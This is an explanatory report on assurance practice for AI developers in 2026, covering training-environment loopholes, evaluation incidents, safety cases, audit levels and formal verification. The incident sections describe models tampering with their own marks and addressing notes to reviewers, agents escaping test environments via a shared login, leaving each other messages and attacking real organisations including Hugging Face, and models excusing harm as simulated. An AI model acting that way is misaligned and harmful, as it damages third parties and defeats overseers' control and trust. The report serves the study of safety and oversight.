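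Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's leak to several misconfigurations, and describes code that had become messy as it accumulated. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in use, and flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from broken tasks to loopholes that let a model earn marks by cheating. Environments must now conform to an agreed specification, and a repaired one needs a new certificate before anyone can train on it. Aviation has long required similar control over versions. The process still depends on people, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

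The loopholes matter because models learn from them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before this began and changed the training environments.

To test what such loopholes can do, it later trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own marks. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved as much. The experiment shows how an ordinary software fault can become a fault in the model, since repairing the environment afterwards doesn't undo what the model has learned. But the company ran it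 on its own model and used a high concentration of bad environments, so it doesn't show how much harm the occasional loophole does.

### An open connection at Anthropic's testing partner

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers, partly to decide what safeguards the model needs. In some of these tests, built by the security firm Irregular, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but the test environment was online, and Claude attacked real organisations.

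Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

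The earliest of these incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident prompted it to look. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. It dated from January, so the open connection had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

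Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment would have exposed the fault before the first test. Anthropic says that careful checks of every internet path and live monitoring would have caught the problem sooner. As at CrowdStrike, two parts of a system relied on different assumptions and nobody compared them. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state what is out of bounds and monitor runs as they happen.

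### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment during a security test called ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service that many of OpenAI's research tasks accessed with the same login. Agents used this service to leave each other messages, and they exploited flaws in it, some of them previously unknown, to reach the internet.

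OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out how many chances the company had to stop this.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
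| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings the service down, and responders find that an intruder has had administrator-level control of it |
| 7 July | Security tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |

About eight weeks passed between the internal team's first observation and the discovery. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers.

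Several routine precautions might have helped. Separate logins with narrow permissions would have limited what one agent could do to a service that others relied on. A check that every task was solvable would have removed a strong temptation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of all, OpenAI needed a rule about who must stop a test. Responders found the right evidence in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of the messages.

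OpenAI has since given its research systems several independent layers of isolation and tightened its rules for responding to alerts. In the most serious cases, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the National Research Council's committee wanted.

OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring of chains of thought, which had not covered these tests. It says its present monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch a different incident.

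### Configuration or behaviour?

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In a later assessment it partly withdrew this, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models claimed to believe. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now faults its models for interpreting evidence in ways that excused their actions and for being willing to cause harm to finish a task.

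The models also behaved differently from each other. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. The research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though it carried on in most reruns.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. For an incident like Anthropic's, a rough model is

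P(harm) = P(environment is open) × P(model attacks, if it is open).

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Better training therefore reduced the chance of a severely harmful action by less than two-thirds, whereas testing the connection could bring the chance of an unsealed environment close to zero. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

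But the two factors are not independent when the model looks for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did. Conventional software usually fails when an input happens to trigger a fault, but a persistent agent with an impossible task will search for faults, so the model's behaviour makes the environment more likely to fail. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for this kind of probing, partly because some training tasks were broken. Some agents nevertheless declined to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical".

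A sealed environment also can't help once somebody deliberately connects the model to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test and reported in August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. Customers give agents internet access every day, though with safeguards that these tests left out. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that the instructions and surrounding software in its products can make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer.

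Monitors are not fully independent of the model either. A new monitor that Anthropic tried, which reads chains of thought after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

### Code written by AI

AI models now write much of the software that AI developers use. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was involved in more than 30% of the company's new code, a figure that is probably out of date now. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and they don't measure how many faults the code contains or how carefully people reviewed it.

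Independent evidence on quality is mixed, and most of it concerns tools from 2025 or earlier. The security firm Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that could be completed securely or insecurely, and 45% of the solutions contained a security flaw. Larger and newer models did no better. CodeRabbit, which sells automatic code review, examined 470 changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI as in the others. Both companies profit from concern about bad code, and Veracode chose tasks in which security flaws were likely.

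In 2025 Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who had no product to sell, compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced code faster for a month or two. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and the complexity of the code by about 40%, and these increases lasted, though a warning is not necessarily a fault. Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers also linked AI use with more changes that teams had to reverse or urgently repair, but surveys of this kind can't establish the cause.

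The best evidence of no decline in code quality comes from a 2025 experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues. They had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, add a feature to a program with or without AI assistance. Other developers then extended the results without AI and without knowing which code had been written with it. The code written with AI was no harder to extend, and its measured quality was not significantly different. The task was small, though, and experienced people controlled the result. The Cursor study followed whole projects for months, long enough for poor code to accumulate.

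The amount of code may also matter more than its quality per line. If AI triples the amount of code and the fault density stays the same, the number of faults triples too, but the number of experienced reviewers does not. Anthropic had this problem with its training environments in early 2026, when production outpaced vetting. Automatic review can help, and Anthropic uses it for changes to its infrastructure, though a model that reviews code may miss the same faults as the model that wrote it. Anthropic did not attribute any of its 2025 serving faults to code written by AI.

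### How complete is the record?

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the companies responsible. When Anthropic described its serving faults, it said it doesn't usually share so much technical detail.

Outside investigators depend on the companies for access. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the missed warnings of May and June. Anthropic has given METR broader access to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, initially for eight weeks. Evaluators told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that no standard governs what such reports must include, and one called transparency "quite poor overall".

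The record of incidents also depends on which companies search for them. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts. After finding the fourth, it expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A company that never searched would have nothing to disclose and would appear safer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry.

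These cases don't show whether AI developers write worse software than other companies. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that rate covers only one company's security tests, in which it had told the models to attack. Other software firms don't publish a comparable rate for their internal test systems.

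## Which established assurance practices carry over to AI development?

Many of the faults in AI developers' own software were in conventional code, which developers could assure much as the aviation industry does. For example, engineers can write down the ordinary requirement that the test environment must have no route to the internet, test it before every run, and control who changes the network settings. The model is harder to assure because each practice relies on knowledge that engineers usually have about a conventional program but often lack about a trained network.

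| Practice | What it presupposes | Does a model meet this? | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers know what the system is for and how each function can fail | Partly: they can list serious harms, but not all the uses | Analysis that works backwards from harms, and tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Requirements | Somebody can state the correct behaviour precisely | Only for narrow rules | Training examples, written guidance and firm limits on actions |
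| Tracing requirements to code | Each requirement corresponds to identifiable parts of the program | No | Links from each rule to the tests that check it |
| Coverage testing | The structure of the code reflects what the program does | No | Coverage of situations instead of code |
| Change control | Versions stay fixed, and engineers can tell what a change affects | Versions can stay fixed, but effects are hard to predict | Repeating the tests after every change |
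| Independent assessment | Assessors have a standard, the skill and enough access | In principle, but there is no agreed standard | Audits with graded access |
| Incident reporting | People notice failures, keep records and share the causes | Mostly | Stored transcripts, searches of past runs and public reports |

### Hazards and requirements

The hazard analysis of the thrust reversers started from a known function and traced what would happen if it failed or came on at the wrong time. A general-purpose model has no list of known functions to start from. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the developer doesn't know everything customers will use the model for and discovers many of its capabilities only after training.

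Analysts can still start from a serious harm and work out what capabilities a model would need to cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does this. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks have been sufficiently reduced. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. This resembles aviation's assurance levels, except that the grade depends on what the model can do rather than on what happens when it fails. A model that often got drug doses wrong but could not attack a computer would cross no threshold. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

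Requirements transfer much less well. The rule for the thrust reversers fits in one sentence and covers every combination of inputs. Nobody can write such a rule for "helpful and harmless", a common summary of what developers want from a chatbot. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. A parent needs the answer to keep a kitchen safe, but a poisoner could also use it. The right reply depends on what the user said earlier and how easy the information is to find elsewhere, and reasonable people would still disagree about some cases. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American research workshop, calls safety for chatbots "less well-defined" than for robots and says its interpretation depends on context.

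In practice, training data take the place of a specification, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee on learned components in cars, robots and power grids. Examples are a weak specification because they give the right answer only for the inputs they include. If an input consisted of 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million, and ten thousand examples would leave 99% of them without a specified answer. To those, the network applies a general pattern it learned in training, which may be the wrong one. A network trained to recognise cows from photographs of them in fields may be recognising grass instead.

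Developers also write guidance for their models in ordinary language, but somebody must interpret it in each new case. They can still set precise requirements for actions, such as "never refund more than $100 without approval", and conventional software can enforce them. OpenAI has adopted one such rule. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that responsible frontier training has no live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models continually try to get out. Engineers can specify, implement and test that rule without knowing what "harmless" means.

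### Tracing and coverage

Aviation engineers also trace code back to requirements. If they find code that serves no requirement, they remove it or find out why it is there. Nobody can do this with a model, because the same learned numbers help to calculate a refund and to write a poem, and no line of code or known group of those numbers corresponds to a rule such as "don't insult customers".

The National Academies' committee thought the size of the largest models and their training data had so far made tracing "virtually impossible". Researchers can sometimes identify training examples that influenced an output, but the committee found such methods labour-intensive. A developer can still link each rule to its tests. Those links show whether anyone tested the rule, but not whether the model also learned something nobody asked for.

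Coverage testing fails for a similar reason. In ordinary code, different behaviour usually comes from different lines, so a line that no test has reached is a warning that some behaviour may be untested. The program that runs a language model repeats the same calculations with different numbers, so a single prompt can run nearly all of the code and still leave most of the model's behaviour untested.

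In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed measuring how thoroughly a neural network has been tested by counting the artificial neurons, or small units of calculation, that the tests activate. Three years later Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests designed to raise this count exposed fewer defects and used inputs that were less natural. Their experiments used much smaller networks than today's language models, but the results don't support using the count in place of MC/DC, the strictest coverage test in aviation.

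Testers can try to cover situations instead. Suppose they describe customers' requests by ten features, such as language and length, with five possible values each. That gives 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values for any two features. This helps only with the features on the list, and nobody can confirm before release that the list includes everything that matters. The order of events also matters. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that tests with single prompts may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

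### Changes and incidents

A developer can freeze a model's weights, instructions and tools, and give the combination a version number. A customer often can't, because the supplier may update the model without asking. Lee and colleagues note that such updates undermine any certificate that assumes a fixed product. Even the developer can't tell from reading a change what it will affect, so the alternative is to retest everything. A customer who wants to rule out failure rates above 0.1% needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If the supplier updates the model every month, that comes to about 36,000 runs a year.

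Developers have begun to set rules for when to reassess their models' safety. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that under European rules OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new connection to other software raises the risk. These early revisions matter more than the six-month schedule, since OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready for release within about a month.

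Incident reporting carries over best. It doesn't require understanding how the model works, and AI developers have an advantage over aviation because they can store a complete transcript of everything an agent did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, then turned those failures into new tests before restoring limited access. Aviation investigators do much the same, but they are independent of the manufacturer and can usually find a physical cause or a faulty requirement. An AI developer may be able to reproduce a failure without learning why the model behaved that way.

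### Standards for narrow machine learning

Standards bodies have made more progress with networks that do one job, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image, but these networks still fall far short of the reliability that safety-critical systems commonly require. The National Academies' committee contrasted the best accuracy on a well-known image test, 97%, with a required error rate of one in a billion. The test's 3% error rate is about 30 million times higher, but the comparison is only illustrative because the test counts errors per photograph, while aviation's target counts catastrophes per hour.

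The committee wanted engineers to use the system around the network to close the gap, for example by adding radar or a detector for unfamiliar images. Six detectors that each missed 3% of objects would reach the target if they failed independently, since 0.03⁶ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. But heavy rain can blind several sensors at once, so engineers can't assume independence, just as they couldn't for separately written programs. The committee judged that, as of the end of 2024, language models were not yet ready for safety-critical use.

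The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. Suppose a network must find the runway in a camera image during landing. Engineers first define its operating domain, perhaps paved runways in daylight from up to five kilometres away. They then write requirements for the data, such as enough images for each weather condition and sun angle, and someone checks that the collected images meet them. After training, they test the network on images it has never seen. They then freeze it, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its results. Requirements for data thus serve some of the purposes that requirements for code serve in DO-178C.

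The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in aviation in 2021, extended it in 2024, and opened a consultation on a formal proposal in November 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, since 2019. Its first edition would cover only models that finish learning before they enter service. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to extend existing car safety standards to learned components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary document that can later become a full standard.

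None of these extends to general-purpose models, because every step depends on a limited task. A chatbot's operating domain is whatever people type. Its developer collects much of the training text from the internet without planning for each kind of situation, and many requests have no single right answer to test against. As Al-Refai and colleagues note, an older car standard, ISO 21448, calls for a system to detect when it has left its operating domain and switch to a safe fallback. A model that accepts any request can't do this, because its domain has no boundary.

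A company could come closer to established assurance practice by using a general-purpose model for one narrow job. If the model only sorts refund requests, the company can define the domain, collect representative requests and test the model on them. The company still can't inspect the training data or stop the supplier's updates.

For the models themselves, developers rely on broader standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI but does not specify what evidence a particular model needs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

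### How a safety case works

When no standard lists the necessary evidence, a developer can use a safety case to argue directly that a system is safe enough. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as a way for AI developers to justify decisions to develop or release a model. Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, *evidence* is a result or document that people can trust, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good case also records the doubts that could defeat it.

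The following is an invented example for a frontier model in training.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | During this training run, the model will not affect any computer outside its test environment |
| Argument | The model would have to get through three barriers, and each barrier is enough to stop it |
| Evidence | Records of the network settings, and 3,000 failed attempts by an earlier model to get out |
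| Doubts | The barriers may share a weakness, the new model may be better at escaping, and someone may change a setting during the run |

By the rule of three, the 3,000 attempts exclude only escape rates above 0.1%, and a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand escapes in a training run of a million tasks. The case therefore depends mainly on the barriers. If each of the three fails independently with probability one in a thousand, all three fail together with probability one in a billion. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a shared login opens all three, the total probability is about one in 10,000, and improving the individual barriers would hardly change it. The possibility of a shared login deserves the most work, because at OpenAI in July 2026 many research tasks reached an internal service through one login.

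The developer can respond to a doubt by providing more evidence, changing the system, weakening the claim or openly accepting the remaining risk. The shared login would be much easier to overlook in a list of test results without an argument.

The argument in a safety case must also change as models improve. When AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, began its work on safety cases, it noted that existing models lacked the capabilities to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Tests showing that a model lacked these capabilities were enough. Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer must instead show that safeguards will contain it. Anthropic sketched hypothetical safety cases for a harder situation, in which a model might deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring. Test results are then weaker evidence because the model has some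 control over them.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and their tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

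*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what happened when six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case. They praised its clarity and the release of its tests, but it did not define "severe harm", so they had to supply their own threshold of a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether the case covered the model's tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind published no hazard analysis with the case, and the reviewers could not establish whether it had influenced any decision about releasing the model.

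Their most important objection concerns the first step. They looked for examples of severe harm that had not required stealth and found the CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by a single faulty update. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty code in 2012, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold, and both it and the CrowdStrike failure were accidents, whereas the safety case concerns deliberate harm. CrowdStrike is still a good example, because a model would need only one harmful change that reviewers mistook for honest work to cause deliberate damage, and that takes less skill than deceiving them for months. This shows that DeepMind had not established the first step of its safety case, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

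The reviewers raised another problem that tests alone can't solve. DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below the alert threshold, later models would not reach the dangerous level before the next regular test. But the case relies on models lacking certain abilities, and the company is working to increase one of them, awareness of their own situation, because it also makes models more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observations would invalidate it.

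### Safety before release

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a broader criticism of safety cases for frontier AI, which is that they mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. In established industries, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system leaves service. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of many decisions made during their design, not merely because they pass the tests at the end. They add that researchers justify safety cases for AI by the record of safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods that produced the record.

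The mistakes in training at Anthropic and OpenAI support the case for gathering evidence from earlier stages of development. If software has rewarded a model for innocent-looking reasoning, the model may do well in a release test that searches its reasoning for bad intentions. Only the training records would reveal the mistake. But the comparison with engines goes too far in one respect, because an engineer can calculate the stress on a turbine blade from its design, while nobody can calculate a model's behaviour from its training data. Evidence from earlier stages can show that the developer avoided known mistakes, but it can't replace the tests at the end.

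OpenAI moved some way towards this view on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

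The documents would cover the training itself, the barriers around the model and the monitoring. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account, describes the procedure. A second person looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If that rule had covered OpenAI's security tests, it might have helped with alerts that nobody answered, but not with the alert of June 2026, which staff investigated before deciding that the test could continue.

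Letting any one reviewer veto a run catches more serious flaws than requiring a majority vote to stop it. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, while a majority will do so only half the time. A single veto also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs, 27% of them will be stopped. The benefit in practice is probably smaller, because the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company.

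The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines do not cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before each new stage. Mowshowitz welcomed the September guidelines but doubted that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even when a barrier stops it. Aviation treats near misses in much the same way, because in both cases the next one may not be averted.

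### When a safety case becomes advocacy

A company usually writes a safety case because it wants to do something, such as release a model, so the writers may look for supporting evidence and stop once they have enough. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that safety cases distort people's reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

Safety cases in other industries have not always led people to look harder for dangers. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

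Feakins and colleagues reply that such "paper safety" comes from doing safety cases badly. When people identify hazards from the start and change the design in response, the case records that work rather than merely defending the result. They describe good practice fairly, but they don't explain how to make a company follow it under commercial pressure. Greenblatt's alternative has the same weakness, since a company can also collect evidence selectively.

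A better safeguard is to have someone argue against the safety case. The reviewers of DeepMind's case developed three counter-arguments, and OpenAI's dissenting report has the same purpose. An earlier proposal would have regulators consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that using both would fail for AI.

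A safety case is useful only if it can change the release decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations. But they cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to act without permission. This shows that internal evidence can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that a safety case would stop one, because the model's faults would also have annoyed customers, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to cancel.

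### Levels of independent assessment

Outside assessors have less reason to defend the company's decision, but their conclusions depend on what they can see. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers.

Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, with outside tests and some non-public information. This is roughly the best current practice. At Level 2, auditors see much more internal material, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as well as its models. The institute proposed Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 require much deeper and longer-lasting access, because auditors must increasingly be able to detect a company that is trying to deceive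 them. Level 4 is meant to provide enough assurance to support an international treaty, and auditors don't yet have all the methods it would need.

The institute's levels describe how far an outsider can trust the audit, whereas the levels of DO-178C and IEC 61508 depend on how bad a failure would be. A dangerous model could therefore receive only a Level 1 audit, and a Level 4 audit could still find that a company's safeguards are poor. A complete scheme would need a rule that more dangerous models get deeper audits. Al-Refai and colleagues also want graded certification for AI agents, patterned on aviation and the car industry.

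Recent reviews show how much access matters. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked almost entirely from public documents, which is less access than even Level 1 requires, and many of their criticisms concern information that DeepMind may have had but didn't publish. METR and Redwood Research's analysis of the Hugging Face attack left out the missed warnings of May and June because OpenAI had limited what the analysis could cover. Level 2 auditors, whose remit includes the company's own decisions, would have had grounds to ask for records of those warnings.

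## What does formal verification prove, and what has it cost?

A mathematical proof can cover every input, unlike the tests that supply much of the evidence in AI developers' safety cases. Engineers have completed such proofs for an operating-system kernel, a compiler and parts of Amazon's cloud, and these projects provide some evidence of what the proofs cost and which failures they prevent.

### Proving a sorting function correct

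This short Python program sorts a list of numbers. In Python, `items[0]` is the first item of a list, `items[1:]` is everything after it, and `+` joins two lists.

```
def insert(x, items):
    if items == [] or x <= items[0]:
        return [x] + items
    return [items[0]] + insert(x, items[1:])

def sort(items):
    if items == []:
        return []
    return insert(items[0], sort(items[1:]))
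```

Somebody must first write the specification. For a sorting program, it is not enough to require that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the condition on repeats, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2.

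The next step is to turn the program and the specification into logical statements that must be true if the program is correct. The main one is that if `items` is in order, then the result of `insert` is in order and contains x and everything in `items`. There are three cases.

- If `items` is empty, the result is x alone, which is in order.
- If x is no bigger than the first item, x goes at the front. The first item is the smallest, so x is no bigger than any of them.
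- If x is bigger than the first item, that item stays at the front and the program inserts x into the rest. Nothing in the rest is smaller than the first item, and neither is x, so the result is in order if the shorter insertion worked.

The third case relies on the statement being true for shorter lists. The first case proves it for the empty list, so it holds for lists of one item, then two, and so on for every length. The same reasoning shows that `sort` is correct. If the programmer had typed `>=` instead of `<=`, the second case would require proving that x is no bigger than the first item from the fact that x is at least as big, and nobody could complete the proof.

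Finally, a program checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a small set of logical rules. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the proof program Isabelle confines this checking to a small core, and can also export a proof for a separate, simpler checker to examine. The checker rejects a wrong step no matter who wrote it or how they found the proof.

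The proof covers all of the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁶ lists of ten 32-bit numbers, far too many to test. But it applies to an ideal version of Python with unlimited memory. With its standard settings, real Python stops this program on a list of a few thousand numbers, because each call to `sort` makes another before it finishes, and Python limits how many calls can be unfinished at once.

### From type checkers to proof assistants

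Verification tools differ in how much they can prove and how much work they need from people.

| Tool | How it works | What it can prove | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Applies fixed rules to the code | The program never adds a number to a function, for example | Almost none |
| Model checker | Explores every state that a finite model can reach | A design never reaches a forbidden state | Writing the model and the property |
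| Automatic solver | Looks for values that make a statement false, or proves that none exist | Many properties of code with simple loops and data | Writing the specification, and often hints |
| Proof assistant | Checks a proof that a person guides | Nearly anything that mathematics can express | Months or years of expert work |

A model checker would suit a railway junction, where the model might include the signals, points and trains, and the forbidden state is two trains on one section of track. Its weakness is that there can be too many states to check. Twenty parts with ten states each have 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3,000 years to check at a billion a second. Practical tools avoid much of this work, but in the university lecture *Verification and seL4*, Heiser (2021) warns that model checking can't generally prove code correct. A proof about a model also doesn't show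 that the code matches the model.

Automatic solvers work on the code itself and can be very quick, but to handle a loop they usually need an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass, and a person often has to supply it. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq don't have these limits, because a person can provide whatever idea the proof needs. People have used them to write the best-known proofs of real software, including the one for seL4.

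### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel, or core, has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. A *microkernel* keeps the kernel as small as possible and runs everything else, such as file storage and device drivers, as ordinary programs with limited permissions. In July 2009 a team in Sydney led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof that the C code of the seL4 microkernel meets its specification. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) reports that the proof took 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code, or more than 23 lines of proof per line of C.

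The team wrote an abstract specification of what each operation does, then a detailed design of how it does it, and then the C code. One proof shows that the abstract specification allows everything the design can do, and a second shows that the design allows everything the code can do. Klein and colleagues recorded the effort this took.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
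| Tools and proof libraries that other projects can reuse | 9 |
| Preparing the two formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the design meets the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code meets the design | 3 |
| **Total for the kernel and the first proof** | **22.7** |
| Security proofs, added later | 4.1 |
| Proof that the machine code matches the C code, added later | 2 |

The first total comes to $362 per line of code. The team compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the sixth of seven grades in the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimated that a conventional project would have cost about $8.7 million at that rate and given less assurance. The comparison somewhat favors seL4, because only the $1,000 figure includes outside evaluation and certification. That figure is also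 a rule of thumb, not a measurement. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that proof can compete on price with the strictest conventional methods.

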